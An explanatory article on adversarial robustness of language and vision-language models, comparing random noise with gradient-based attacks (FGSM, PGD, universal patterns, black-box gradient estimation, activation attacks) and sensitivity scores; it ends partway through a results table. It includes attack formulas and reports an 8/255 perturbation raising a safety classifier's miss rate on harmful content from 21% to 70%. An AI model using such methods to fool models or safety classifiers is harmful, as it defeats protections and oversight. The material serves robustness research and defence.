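# Why language and vision-language models withstand random perturbations but fail under targeted ones

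## What random and targeted perturbations are, and how their sizes are compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also accepts images. Both kinds of model first convert their input into long lists of numbers. A perturbation is a slight change to those numbers, which anyone with access to them can make. A *random perturbation* uses no information about the model. The usual example is Gaussian noise, which shifts every number by an independent draw from a bell curve. A *targeted perturbation* uses information about the model to choose where to make the change, in which direction, or both.

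Models tend to withstand random perturbations but fail under targeted ones of the same size. This weakness is older than today's models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists 2004 attacks on linear spam filters in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and dates an effective method against neural networks to 2013, when groups led by Szegedy and Biggio found it independently. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered by targeted perturbations.

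### From pixels and words to the next token

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three values each, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack papers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest step 1/255, or about 0.004. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, an image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per value, and a perturbation is an arrow from that point to a nearby one.

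*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, the basis of many current image encoders. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. With P = 16, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches of 768 values each. The model multiplies each patch's values by a learned matrix to get a patch vector, adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position, and passes the sequence through transformer layers, which combine information across patches. Because the first step is a matrix multiplication, even a slight change to a pixel shifts the patch vector in proportion.

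*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to pass the image to the language model, using LLaVA-MORE, which joins the image encoder CLIP to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A trained component, the projector, maps every patch vector into the space that the language model uses for words, and the resulting vectors are placed before the text in one sequence. Some models also reduce the number of image vectors. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896 image into 4,096 patches and averages their vectors down to 256. Llama 3.2 Vision instead brings in the image information through extra attention layers, one after every fourth layer of the language model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025)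 compares this design with the projector design.

The model splits text into tokens and looks up each one in a table that holds one vector, called a *token embedding*, for each vocabulary entry.

From there on, the model processes words and projected image patches in the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. It begins as the embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into the model's probabilities for the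 next token.

Experimenters can perturb pixels, token embeddings, or the residual stream halfway through the network. A real internal vector may have an *activation plateau* around it, a neighbourhood within which changes barely affect the output.

### Boundaries, gradients and budgets

*Breach in the Shield* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as classification, because the model outputs probabilities over a fixed list of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, it keeps only the classes A, B, C and D. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the model's top answer changes; on the boundary between A and B, the two have equal probability. A perturbation can lower the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55 without moving the input across the boundary, so the answer remains A.

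An attacker can use the *gradient* to decide how to change an input. The attacker picks a quantity to increase, usually the model's error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per input value, and each entry is the rate at which the error grows as that value increases. Together the entries give the direction in which the error increases fastest. Training also uses gradients, but it uses them to adjust the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. A *sensitive direction* is any direction along which an unusually small change alters the output, and the gradient is the standard tool for finding one.

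A test also needs a *perturbation budget*, which is the largest change it allows, and a norm to measure that change. The *L2 norm* is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The *L-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single coordinate. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each pixel value may change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum, though all of them may change at once.

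Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very simple gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

*Projected gradient descent* does the same thing in many small steps. The attack starts at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, moves every value a short distance up or down according to the gradient's sign, and pulls back any value that has strayed past the limit. Then it computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats. In symbols, with α for the step length and Π for the pulling back,

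x_next = Π[x + α · sign(∇L(x))]

(The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the error. In effect it climbs.)

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard attack by showing that it is dependable. For individual images of handwritten digits and small objects, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The runs ended far apart but with very similar errors. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the error stayed considerably higher than at a random point within the budget. Some of the perturbations pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image, so an attack's final direction need not match the gradient at the start.

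An attack may also use less than its full budget, for example after clipping to the valid range and rounding to whole pixel steps. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports the measured sizes from a test on current vision-language models with a limit of 8/255, or 0.0314. None of the 120,000 saved images exceeded the limit. For InternVL3.5-2B, the mean L-infinity perturbation size was 0.0298 among images that changed at all. A careful comparison uses the measured sizes rather than the budget.

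### Choosing the place and choosing the direction

An attacker can use knowledge of a model to choose where to change an image. Dai and colleagues scored every part of an image for sensitivity and masked the ten most sensitive patches. They used the scores only to place the mask, not to choose its content. The fast gradient sign method instead changes every pixel by the same amount and uses the model to determine whether to raise or lower each one.

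Many attacks combine the two. In their tests on text, Dai and colleagues found the most sensitive 0.1% of embedding dimensions and then ran a gradient attack on only those dimensions. Location can matter even when the budget sets the same limit for every pixel. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that an attack under an L-infinity limit is weaker when its updates go to regions with little influence.

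The distinction between choosing which patches to change and choosing a direction is mathematically loose, since a change to ten patches is also a direction in the full space, with zeros everywhere else. But it determines which random control is fair. A mask on ten sensitive patches should be compared with the same mask on ten randomly chosen patches, and a pattern of gradient signs with a pattern of random signs.

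Much of the security literature uses "targeted" more narrowly. NIST calls an attack targeted when the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and untargeted when any wrong answer will do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way. In one of its examples, a faint change to a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair led the model BLIP-2 to caption it as a pencil drawing of a sports car, close to the Porsche sketch the researchers had chosen beforehand. Fox and colleagues ran what they call untargeted attacks, which only aim to make answers wrong. Both studies' attacks are targeted in contrast to random noise, because the attacker used a gradient to shape the change.

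An attacker can also get the information without access to the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could only send images and read replies. They estimated the gradient by adding many small random changes to the image, recording how much each one shifted the reply, and averaging the changes weighted by those shifts. The perturbation they built from this estimate was targeted, even though the changes used to estimate it were random. They also built perturbations on publicly available models such as CLIP and used them against other models, which works better the more alike the models are.

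### Two changes of equal size

Take a 224-by-224 colour image on the scale from 0 to 1 and move every one of its 150,528 values by 8/255, some up and some down. The L-infinity size is 8/255, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe as the most common budget for tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The L2 length is

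√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2

The signs of the changes do not affect the L2 length, because squaring removes them. Choosing each sign by coin toss gives a random perturbation of length 12.2, and taking the signs from the gradient gives a targeted perturbation of the same length. Both change the same number of values by the same amount, so their L2 and L-infinity norms are equal. They differ only in direction, so any difference in their effect on the model comes from direction (a random direction rarely points towards the decision boundary). A value already close to 0 or 1 may not have room to move the full distance, so the lengths need checking again after clipping.

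Salvatore and colleagues note that the expected squared distance between two points drawn at random from a D-dimensional unit cube is D/6. With 150,528 dimensions, that is 25,088, which corresponds to a distance of about 158. A perturbation of length 12.2 is therefore roughly a thirteenth of the typical distance between two images of pure noise.

Choosing the sign of each pixel's change by coin toss gives a *matched baseline*, a random control equal in size to the targeted change. Goodfellow and colleagues used one when training networks to classify handwritten digits. A network trained in the ordinary way misclassified 89.4% of their gradient-sign images. Training on images with random changes of plus or minus ε at every pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on images with gradient-sign changes of the same size lowered it to 17.9%.

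Comparing random noise with a targeted attack can show that direction matters only if the noise is at least as large as the attack. Suppose noise of length 2 leaves an answer intact and an attack of length 12 changes it. Noise of length 12 might have changed it too, so the difference could be due to size alone. If noise larger than the attack still does no harm, the evidence that direction matters is stronger than if the two were the same size.

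Equality in one norm does not bring equality in the other:

| Change to a 224-by-224 image | L-infinity size | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255, random or gradient signs | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| Uniform noise between −8/255 and +8/255 | 0.031 | 7.0 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 8/255 | about 0.14 | 12.2 |
| A 7-by-7 block of pixels turned from black to white | 1 | 12.1 |

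Uniform noise within the attack's L-infinity limit has only slightly more than half the attack's L2 length. Gaussian noise with the same L2 length as the attack changes about a third of the pixel values by more than that limit. A small white square that anyone would notice has almost the same L2 length as a faint change spread over the whole picture.

Perturbation sizes are also hard to compare when they are measured on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which on that network's internal scale was the smallest step an 8-bit image can take. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is 0.004. Token embeddings and the residual stream have no natural unit, and their vectors vary much more along some directions than others. A random vector with the same length as a targeted perturbation may therefore be unlike anything the model produces, so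 some matched baselines also copy the statistical structure of real vectors.

Testing a model on many random changes estimates its *average-case robustness*, or how often it withstands such changes, while an attack tests its *worst-case robustness*, or whether it withstands every change within the budget.

### Why typed text has no exact counterpart

A continuous image perturbation loses little when it is rounded so the image can be saved to a file. Under a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can move up to eight steps in either direction, which leaves up to 17 possible values. An attacker can then send the rounded image to anyone.

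Text doesn't allow similarly small changes, because each token must be one vocabulary entry or another. The smallest possible edit, according to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour. That is a large change by the standards of embedding attacks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the gaps for BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 token embeddings. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart in the L-infinity norm, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations in that work were limited to 0.001, a thirtieth of the smallest gap. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), even after substantial changes to the embeddings, the nearest token to each altered vector was still the original one.

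A perturbed embedding usually matches no text, so someone typing into a chat window cannot enter it, though someone running the model on their own machine can. Embedding tests measure how the network responds near real inputs, and their results cannot be used as a failure rate for typed prompts. A vision-language model with a projector is more exposed because an outsider can move vectors in the language model's input sequence by small continuous amounts by altering the picture.

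## What noise and optimised changes of similar size do to model performance

Heavy, plainly visible noise lowers the scores of recent vision-language models by roughly 2 to 15 percentage points on ordinary tasks. A much fainter change, optimised against the model, can reduce the score almost to zero. But optimised changes with the same perturbation budget vary greatly in how much damage they do, and some do no more than noise. The clearest evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes from testing both kinds of change on the same model.

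### Attacks on LLaVA-1.5 at one budget

Fox and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions from VQAv2, a collection of open-ended questions about photographs. LLaVA answered 87.4% correctly with unaltered images, 80.4% at a budget of 2/255, 79.0% at 8/255 and 76.8% at 16/255. Llama 3.2 Vision started at only 42.8% and scored 36.2%, 33.0% and 36.2% at the same three budgets.

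Fox and colleagues judged Llama the more robust of the two, mainly because of the results at the largest perturbation budgets. At 255/255, LLaVA lost 36 points and Llama about 10. But Llama already got most questions wrong before the attack, so it had fewer right answers to lose. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its starting score and LLaVA lost 10%. Llama's starting score is also suspect, because Meta reports 75.2% for the same model on VQAv2. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own setup, such as how they formatted the prompt. They also cite Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations with Llama 3.2 Vision. In that test, an attack at 8/255 raised the misclassification rate for harmful content from 21% to 70%.

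The scores also suggest that the attack was weak. A budget of 128/255 allows every change that 4/255 allows, so a good attack should do at least as much damage with it. Llama scored 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, although sampling error of 3 to 4 points could explain much of that difference. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still got half the questions right. Some VQAv2 questions are easy to guess without seeing the image, though, and the lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one.

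In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) did far more damage with a budget of 16/255. They computed a single fixed pattern for each image encoder and added it to every picture, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score from 80.0 to 0.3. The other team's attack left a score of 76.8 at the same budget, on questions from the same dataset. Both teams used the version of LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model.

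On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 73.4 to 0.7, which is lower than blind guessing would earn. The model had largely stopped answering the questions and often produced repeated or meaningless phrases. Other models held up better on VQAv2, where InstructBLIP fell from 75.6 to 46.8 and Qwen2.5-VL from 78.8 to 42.8.

Captions changed just as drastically. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how much each caption differed from the clean image's caption, from 1 (same meaning) to 10 (severe change). The average was 9.30 for LLaVA-1.5 and 8.60 for Qwen2.5-VL. As a control, they compared two captions of the same unaltered image, which can differ because the models pick words partly at random. The averages were then 2.25 for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.59 for Qwen2.5-VL.

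Most of the optimised patterns in the study were much weaker. Kim and colleagues adapted three earlier attacks to produce fixed patterns with the same 16/255 limit, and these lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score only to between 69.6 and 74.7. When they asked the model to name the main object in an image, the share of answers that changed ranged from 15% to 94%, depending on which part of the image encoder they had optimised against. On a similar test with unaltered images, about 9% of answers changed between two runs, so the weakest pattern had little effect beyond this normal variation.

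An attack result is thus only an upper limit on worst-case robustness. LLaVA's 76.8% under one attack was no evidence that it would keep three quarters of its answers under another.

### Noise tests on recent models

In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested noise as a side check on a method for training models to look back at the image during long chains of reasoning. They added Gaussian noise to each image in HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions meant to catch models that answer from expectation instead of from the picture. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A person can easily see noise this strong but can still make out what the question is about.

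Three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. The version trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, fell from 62.8% to 53.4%, and the one trained with RECAP fell from 66.6% to 58.5%. Because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, the GRPO version lost around three quarters of its lead over guessing.

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose as noise increases. They asked models to identify the bird species, aircraft type or dog breed in a picture, and added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy, in per cent, as the share of affected pixels rises.

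| Model and subject | No noise | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds | 74.0 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, aircraft | 94.8 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, dogs | 96.7 | 91.4 | 86.8 | 81.7 |
| InternVL3, birds | 61.2 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3, aircraft | 85.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| InternVL3, dogs | 93.1 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 84.5 |

Accuracy declines steadily over this range. Noise damages the models' internal image features more than their answers. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those features. With 15% noise, the classifier's accuracy for InternVL3 fell by 13 points on birds and 25 on dogs, while the accuracy of the model's own multiple-choice answers fell by 2 and 9. The multiple-choice format probably hides some of the damage, because the model only has to choose among a few listed options.

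Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change, since a disturbance can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding. They used small everyday alterations, such as shifting, cropping, scaling and rotating the image, rather than pixel noise. Shifting the image turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy barely moved even though about 6% of answers had changed. A noise test that reports only accuracy could miss the same kind of instability.

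### One model, both kinds of change

Qwen2.5-VL was tested with both noise and attacks, but on different benchmarks, so the drops in its scores are not directly comparable. Gaussian noise lowered its score from 62.8 to 53.4 on HallusionBench, and an optimised pattern lowered it from 78.8 to 42.8 on VQAv2. The noise was also larger. Dividing the L2 length of a change by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the typical change per value, which can be compared between images of different resolutions. This is about 0.2 for Kang and colleagues' noise and at most 0.063, less than a third as much, for a pattern within 16/255.

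These scores still cannot show how much more harmful the attack is. Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned their models and Kim and colleagues had not, so the two teams tested different versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The types of question also differed. A confused model's score can fall towards zero on open-ended questions, but only towards 50% on yes-or-no questions, because it can guess. Kim and colleagues also ran POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether a named object is in the picture. Their pattern lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 84.4% to 55.6%, removing 84% of its lead over guessing. The noise on HallusionBench removed 73%. Most of the gap between the attack and the noise disappears on this measure, although the noise was more than three times as large.

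Kang and colleagues added their noise before preprocessing, so it is also uncertain how much of the noise reached the network. If preprocessing shrinks the image, it averages neighbouring pixels and so weakens the noise.

Yu and colleagues also ran gradient-based attacks, but on separate image encoders rather than the question-answering models they had tested with noise. Accuracy on the bird images fell from 89.0% to 24.9% for EVA-CLIP and from 91.6% to 25.9% for DINOv2. A Vision Transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs fell only from 88.8% to 73.9%. Because encoders differ this much, comparing noise results from one model with attack results from another is unreliable.

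*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) comes closest to a matched test. It examines CLIP, a model that converts images and short texts into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by picking the candidate class name whose vector is closest to the image's. It doesn't generate text, but LLaVA-1.5 and many similar models use a CLIP encoder to process images. Malik and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight datasets of everyday objects, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions.

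CLIP classified 76.1% of the clean images correctly. After 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255, it classified 0.01% correctly. Malik and colleagues also added uniform noise of up to 48/255 to the images. Their reported averages imply that CLIP classified about 65.5% of the clean images correctly with this noise added.

The noise therefore removed about 11 points, and the attack removed all 76. Size cannot explain the difference, because the noise was the larger change in both norms. Its L-infinity limit was 12 times the attack's. Its L2 length was at least 12/√3, or about 7, times the attack's, where the √3 accounts for the noise being spread uniformly within its limit. Clipping pixel values to the valid range would reduce the L2 ratio a little.

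The next table lists the main results. The size column gives the typical change per pixel value, before clipping. The range for salt-and-pepper noise assumes that half the affected pixels turn black and half turn white; the exact figure depends on the picture's original brightness.

| Model and task | Change | Size | Clean score | Score after change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VQAv2 | Attack, 16/255 | up to 0.063 | 87.4 | 76.8 | Fox and colleagues |
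| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VQAv2 | Fixed optimised pattern, 16/255 | up to 0.063 | 80.0 | 0.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VQAv2 | Fixed optimised pattern, 16/255 | up to 0.063 | 78.8 | 42.8 | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, HallusionBench | Gaussian noise | 0.20 | 62.8 | 53.4 | Kang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds | Salt-and-pepper noise, 15% | 0.19 to 0.27 | 74.0 | 65.6 | Yu and colleagues |
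| CLIP, eight datasets | Attack, 4/255 | up to 0.016 | 76.1 | 0.01 | Malik and colleagues |
| CLIP, eight datasets | Uniform noise, up to 48/255 | 0.11 | 76.1 | about 65.5 | Malik and colleagues |

### Large random noise can undo an attack

Malik and colleagues also added the 48/255 noise to images they had already attacked, and accuracy rose from 0.01% to 60.5%. Accuracy on clean images with the same noise was only about 5 points higher, so the noise had removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Most of the remaining loss came from the noise itself.

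The strength of the noise matters more here than its type. Uniform and Gaussian noise of similar strength worked equally well (60.5% and 60.4%), although an earlier defence had relied specifically on Gaussian noise. Noise at the attack's limit of 4/255 gave no effective protection.

Since accuracy recovered, CLIP's response to pixel changes of this size must be far from proportional. If its scores changed in proportion to the pixels, the effects of the attack and the noise would add up. The noise would scatter the scores, but the shift caused by the attack would remain and keep accuracy low.

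Malik and colleagues measured how far noise moves an image's feature vector, the output of the image encoder. Weak noise moves the vectors of attacked images slightly less than those of clean images. As the noise grows, this reverses, and the vectors of attacked images move much further. The same reversal appears with Gaussian noise, with strong colour and geometric changes, and with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

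Their explanation is that an attack moves the image into a small, isolated region where CLIP gives the wrong answer. Weak noise leaves the image inside that region, but strong noise moves it out, and its features land close to those of clean images with the same noise. Two CLIP models trained on attacked images fit this account, since they showed no meaningful difference in movement between clean and attacked images. This evidence is indirect, because such training changes many other things about a model.

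Adding noise to every image as a defence lowers accuracy on clean ones. Malik and colleagues instead used noise to detect attacks. They added moderate noise to each image once and intervened only if its feature vector moved further than a set threshold, which left about 90% of clean images alone. Combining this with an existing defence that computes a corrective change to the image gave 73.2% accuracy on clean images and 69.6% on attacked ones.

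Malik and colleagues computed the attack against plain CLIP and added the noise afterwards, so the attack did not account for this defence. An attacker who expected the noise could look for a change that keeps the answer wrong across many random draws. The 60.5% therefore shows how fragile an ordinary attack is, but does not measure CLIP's worst-case robustness with noise added.

Some attacks are harder to disrupt. Kim and colleagues saved their altered images as JPEG files at quality 90, a mild compression that, like noise, uses no information about the model. Before compression, the alterations changed about 96% of the object names given by both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. After compression, they changed 49% of the names given by LLaVA-1.5 but still changed 89% of those given by Qwen2.5-VL.

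### Optimised changes inside language models

For language models, the evidence on ordinary tasks is less direct. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), Stanislav Fort optimised changes to a model's internal vectors at a few token positions so that the model would continue with a passage he had chosen. In some cases this worked for passages of up to 1,000 tokens.

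Fort found that the longest passage he could force grew in proportion to the number of positions he controlled:

t_max = κ · a

Here a is the number of controlled positions, t_max is the number of tokens the attacker could dictate, and κ is a constant for each model. Doubling the number of controlled positions doubled the length of the passage the attacker could dictate.

Fort also found that fixing one bit of output took control over about 16 to 25 bits of input, across language models whose sizes spanned two orders of magnitude. In a model with 2,048 numbers per position, each stored at 16 bits, one position holds 32,768 bits. At 20 input bits per output bit, that is enough to control about 1,638 bits of output. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a single altered position could dictate roughly 105 tokens. Replacing whole tokens gave much less control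 per position, because a choice of token carries so few bits, but similar control per bit.

Fort's result shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction of a change to a language model's internal vectors, but it includes no accuracy score to compare with a noise test. His goal was also to make the model produce a particular 100-token passage, which is far stricter than making an answer wrong. Random noise would almost never achieve that, even in a model it easily confuses. A fair comparison would add Gaussian noise and optimised changes of equal length to the same token embeddings, gradually increase both, and record how often the model still answers correctly.

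## Finding the fragile pixels, embedding dimensions and weights

Projected gradient descent changes nearly every pixel, so it shows little about which pixels matter. Dai and colleagues gave every pixel, embedding dimension and weight (a number the model learns in training) a sensitivity score, altered only the highest-scoring ones, and measured how far accuracy fell. Across six models, altering a few high-scoring pixels or embedding dimensions lowered accuracy by between 5 and 28 percentage points on average, while altering the same number of randomly chosen ones lowered it by less than one point.

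Using gradients to choose which pixels, embedding dimensions or weights to perturb therefore matters a great deal. The particular score is harder to justify because it ignores how strongly a pixel or weight affects the output.

The study's first preprint, from March 2025, had no random controls for pixels or embeddings. The version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, added these controls and newer models. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

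### From output probabilities to a score

*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) introduced the score, called first-order local influence (FI), for image classifiers. The calculation starts from the model's probabilities for the possible answers, which add up to one. P(y) is the probability of answer y, p is the probability of the answer the model prefers, and ω is a small change to the item being tested. ω is one number for a single weight and three numbers for a colour pixel.

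The quantity to watch is f = −log p, which rises as the model becomes less sure of its preferred answer. Its gradient with respect to ω is g. The second ingredient is the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how fast the whole list of probabilities moves:

G = Σ P(y) · s_y s_yᵀ

Here s_y is the gradient of log P(y) with respect to ω, and the sum runs over all the answers. FI combines the two:

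FI = gᵀ G⁻¹ g

G often has no inverse, because its rank cannot exceed the number of answers. In that case, Shu and Zhu use the pseudo-inverse, which leaves out directions that do not affect the probabilities.

Equivalently, FI is the largest value of (gᵀh)² / (hᵀGh) over all directions h. The numerator is the squared rate at which f changes, and the denominator is the squared rate at which the whole list of probabilities moves. FI is high when most of that movement shifts probability to or from the preferred answer.

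Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and gives B, C and D 0.1 each. The table compares three invented weights.

| Weight | Change in P(A), P(B), P(C), P(D) per unit of weight | FI |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.3, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.43 |
| Second | −0.003, +0.001, +0.001, +0.001 | 0.43 |
| Third | −0.3, +0.3, 0, 0 | 0.18 |

The first weight is a hundred times as powerful as the second but has the same FI. The third has the lowest FI, yet it needs the smallest change to alter the model's answer. If these rates held, B would overtake A after a change of 1 unit in the third weight, compared with 1.5 units in the first.

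### Why FI does not measure effect per unit of change

The tie between the first two weights follows from the formula. Suppose someone measures ω in different units, so that ω′ = kω. Every gradient is then divided by k. For a single weight, g becomes g/k and G becomes G/k², so

FI′ = (g/k)² / (G/k²) = g²/G = FI

The same cancellation occurs when each coordinate has its own scale. If K is the diagonal matrix of scales, g becomes K⁻¹g and G becomes K⁻¹GK⁻¹, so the K's cancel in the product.

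Shu and Zhu wanted this property because they were comparing pixels with weights, and weights in one type of layer with weights in another, and these have no common unit. Pixels in the same picture do have a common unit, so for them the property discards useful information. The usual alternative, the Jacobian norm, is the length of g, so it measures effect per unit of change. *How Stable is the Next Token?*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives a different measure that is also stated as a size. This measure estimates the largest change to a model's internal state that leaves the preferred next token essentially unchanged.

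### A ceiling set by the model's confidence

FI also has an upper limit that depends only on p. Take any direction, and let s be the rate at which the log-probability of the preferred answer changes along it. The probabilities always add up to one, so the rates for all the answers, each multiplied by its probability, must sum to zero. The other answers together must therefore contribute −ps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their share of G is at least p²s²/(1−p). Adding the preferred answer's own share, ps², gives

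G ≥ ps² + p²s²/(1−p) = ps²/(1−p)

and therefore

FI = s²/G ≤ (1−p)/p

FI reaches this ceiling when the probabilities of the other answers all rise or fall in the same proportion, as they do for the first two weights in the table. The ceiling is 0.11 for a model that assigns its answer a probability of 90% and 2.33 for one that assigns 30%.

For many uses of FI, the ceiling is also the exact value. With K possible answers, the list of probabilities can move in K−1 independent ways. If the item under test can produce all of them, some direction produces the proportional change, and FI equals (1−p)/p, which contains no information beyond the model's confidence. A whole image or a whole set of weights can easily produce all K−1.

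Results from image classifiers fit this. Shu and Zhu computed FI for all the pixels of each image together, then for all the network's weights together, and found the two patterns "quite similar". DenseNet121 mostly had lower values than ResNet50 in both cases, which they took as a sign that it was less sensitive. The formula suggests that it was simply more confident. *mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) used FI to pick out vulnerable images before attacking them, and fooled the network on every image with an FI of at least 0.2. By the formula, the network was at most 83% sure on those images.

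Single pixels have the same problem when a question has few options. With four options, the answer probabilities can change in three independent ways, which matches the three channels of a colour pixel. Barring coincidences, every pixel in the picture then has exactly the same FI, so the score cannot rank them.

### Values that break the ceiling

Dai and colleagues illustrated their method with a ScienceQA question about which organism in a food-web diagram is a decomposer. Qwen-VL gave the right answer, bat star, a probability of 0.72 and kelp 0.28. After the researchers masked the ten highest-scoring places in the diagram, the probability of bat star fell to 0.43 and that of kelp rose to 0.57.

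At p = 0.72 the ceiling is 0.39, but the preprint reports values between 0 and 1 in the background and up to 4.9 around the organisms. With four answer options, the values should also have been the same everywhere. The published version includes the same example without these figures.

The researchers may have computed FI over the model's whole vocabulary and rescaled the probabilities to the answer options only for reporting, which would explain both discrepancies. An FI of 4.9 is possible if the preferred answer's probability among all tokens was 0.17 or less. With many thousands of tokens, three colour channels can no longer produce every possible change in the probabilities, so FI would vary from pixel to pixel. However, this explanation would contradict the preprint, which describes the example as a choice among four classes.

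They may instead have used the four options' raw probabilities without rescaling them to add up to one. The ceiling is then 1/p, so the raw probability would have to be 0.20 or less. They may also have added up the scores of neighbouring pixels or rescaled the values for display.

Confidence could also explain their finding about prompts. One prompt told the model to consider every detail of the image, and another told it to focus on entities and relationships and ignore noise. FI values were higher with the first prompt than with the second, which they interpreted as a change in sensitivity to pixels. But if the second prompt only raised the model's confidence from, say, 0.72 to 0.85, the ceiling on FI would fall from 0.39 to 0.18 without any change in how strongly the pixels affect the output. Masking just two places still produced a wrong answer under the second prompt.

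### Masking ten places in an image

The main image test used MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark for vision-language models. Dai and colleagues masked the ten places in each image that scored highest on FI. They repeated the test with the Jacobian norm and with a saliency map, which combines the gradient of the preferred answer with those of the other answers but sets many values to zero. On questions about recognising actions, Qwen-VL's accuracy was 81.4% without masking. It fell to 32.0% with FI, 66.8% with the Jacobian norm and 78.2% with the saliency map. Masking ten random places left it at 81.2%.

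The next table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four question categories for each vision-language model. It also includes the test on embeddings, which used four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Part altered | Unaltered | Random | Saliency map | Jacobian norm | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Ten places in the image | 73.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 45.2 |
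| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ten places in the image | 93.1 | 92.5 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ten places in the image | 93.1 | 92.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
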